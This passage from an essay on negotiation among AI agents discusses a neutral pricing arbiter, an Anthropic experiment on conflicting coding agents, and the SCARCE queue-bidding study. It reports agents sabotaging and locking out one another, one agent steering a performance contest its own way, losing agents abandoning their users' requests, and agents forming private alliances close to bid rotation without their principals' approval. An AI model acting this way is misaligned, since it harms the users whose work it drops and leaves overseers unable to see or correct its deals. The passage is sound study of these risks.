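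The rules can also set a deadline for objections, which protects a seller who has already loaded the van, and limit talks to the disputed term, which keeps them short. But parties often trade one term for another. Suppose a seller accepted $120 instead of $130 because the buyer would collect the desk herself. If the buyer could later switch to delivery without reopening the price, she would get delivery for free. The seller should therefore be able to reopen any term that was traded for the disputed one, so the parties' record must show which terms were linked.

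A neutral program could settle the disputed term. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which agents research and discuss purchases, but ordinary code sets every binding price. The buyer's side gives the arbiter a private spending limit, and the seller's software submits a sealed minimum price. If the limit is at least as high as the minimum, the arbiter offers the midpoint, which is the Nash bargaining solution when both sides care only about price. With a limit of $1,000 and a minimum of $910, a travel package costs $955. If the catalogue price is below the buyer's limit, the arbiter uses the catalogue price instead. The language models cannot choose the numbers, so an agent can't give money away by being too agreeable.

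Whoever supplies the numbers still has a reason to falsify them. If the buyer reports a limit of $930 and the seller a minimum of $980, the arbiter finds no agreement, and both lose a sale that would have left them $90 better off in total. Cognizant concedes that the system has no safeguard against this, and that the final price can reveal private limits. A seller who submitted $910 and sees a price of $955 can work out that the buyer's limit was $1,000. The arbiter would also have to come from a company that both sides trust, and every transaction would depend on it.

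### Agents that discover a clash

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program in different languages. When they discovered the conflict, they had no default to follow and no procedure for objecting. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

The mismatch soon became visible, but in every model tested, the agents quickly mistook it for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into truces that all three agents accepted, takeovers by force, cases in which all but one gave up, and conflicts that never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. When episodes with Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

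These final results make the Mythos models look better than they behaved, because their agents often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force sooner. A rule that let agents act first and negotiate afterwards would be risky with such models, even if they nearly always reached a truce.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in files or in notes attached to their code, cleaned up, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked a human to step in. Asking a human was sensible because the program could not end up in three languages, and only the people who gave the instructions could change them. When the Rust agent won a performance contest it had steered in its own favour, the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for. A default such as "stop and ask when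 another agent is rewriting the same program" would have required them to consult those users.

### Rules that agents make for themselves

Some evidence supports the last step of the design, recording a settlement for later use. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents work on separate programming tasks while sharing one machine. Agents could run or test code only during their turn on the machine. In each negotiating round, they asked for a place in the queue and bid for it with credits. They could also message each other privately before voting on the order. The instructions made the bids the main basis for decisions.

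Agents running on recent models added their own rules. One proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because every agent could apply that rule without further discussion. Another later cited it as the established tie-break. Claude Opus 5 agents made or cited such rules in 19 percent of rounds and reopened settled arrangements in 21 percent. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 agents did the first in 5 to 7 percent of rounds and the second in 8 to 10 percent, and the older and smaller models rarely did either. Some agents gave up a better place to keep an earlier deal, and one explained that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

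GLM-5.3 agents that remembered earlier rounds traded favours in 18 percent of rounds and formed alliances in 27 percent, while those without that memory did neither. These arrangements often broke down late in a run and gave way to bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the reports agents wrote after each task contributed to this by encouraging them to drop any strategy that had not completed the task.

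While building the experiment, Kumar and colleagues also saw agents choose between negotiation and a default. When negotiating time counted towards the agents' deadlines, some came to see it as a "negotiation tax" and avoided it. They could then end up with the scheduler's default order, which sometimes used the machine inefficiently or left an agent without enough time, because the scheduler knew too little about what each agent needed. The researchers stopped counting that time, so they report this only as an observation and give no rates. Similarly, a high cost of objecting leaves the buyer in the example who values the item at 0.45 with a default that doesn't suit her.

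The study did not compare the agents' own rules with a central scheduler on how much work got done, so it is unknown whether the rules led to better use of the machine. Some rules clearly served only a few agents. In a small share of rounds, allied agents favoured each other over a rival with a similar claim. Agreeing to take turns at the front of the queue is also close to bid rotation, in which competing bidders agree on who will win each auction.

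These arrangements developed largely through private messages, without the approval of the agents' principals. If agents reuse past settlements as defaults, their principals need to be able to read the record and remove entries. Otherwise an agent may turn down a better place in the queue to keep a promise its principal has never seen.
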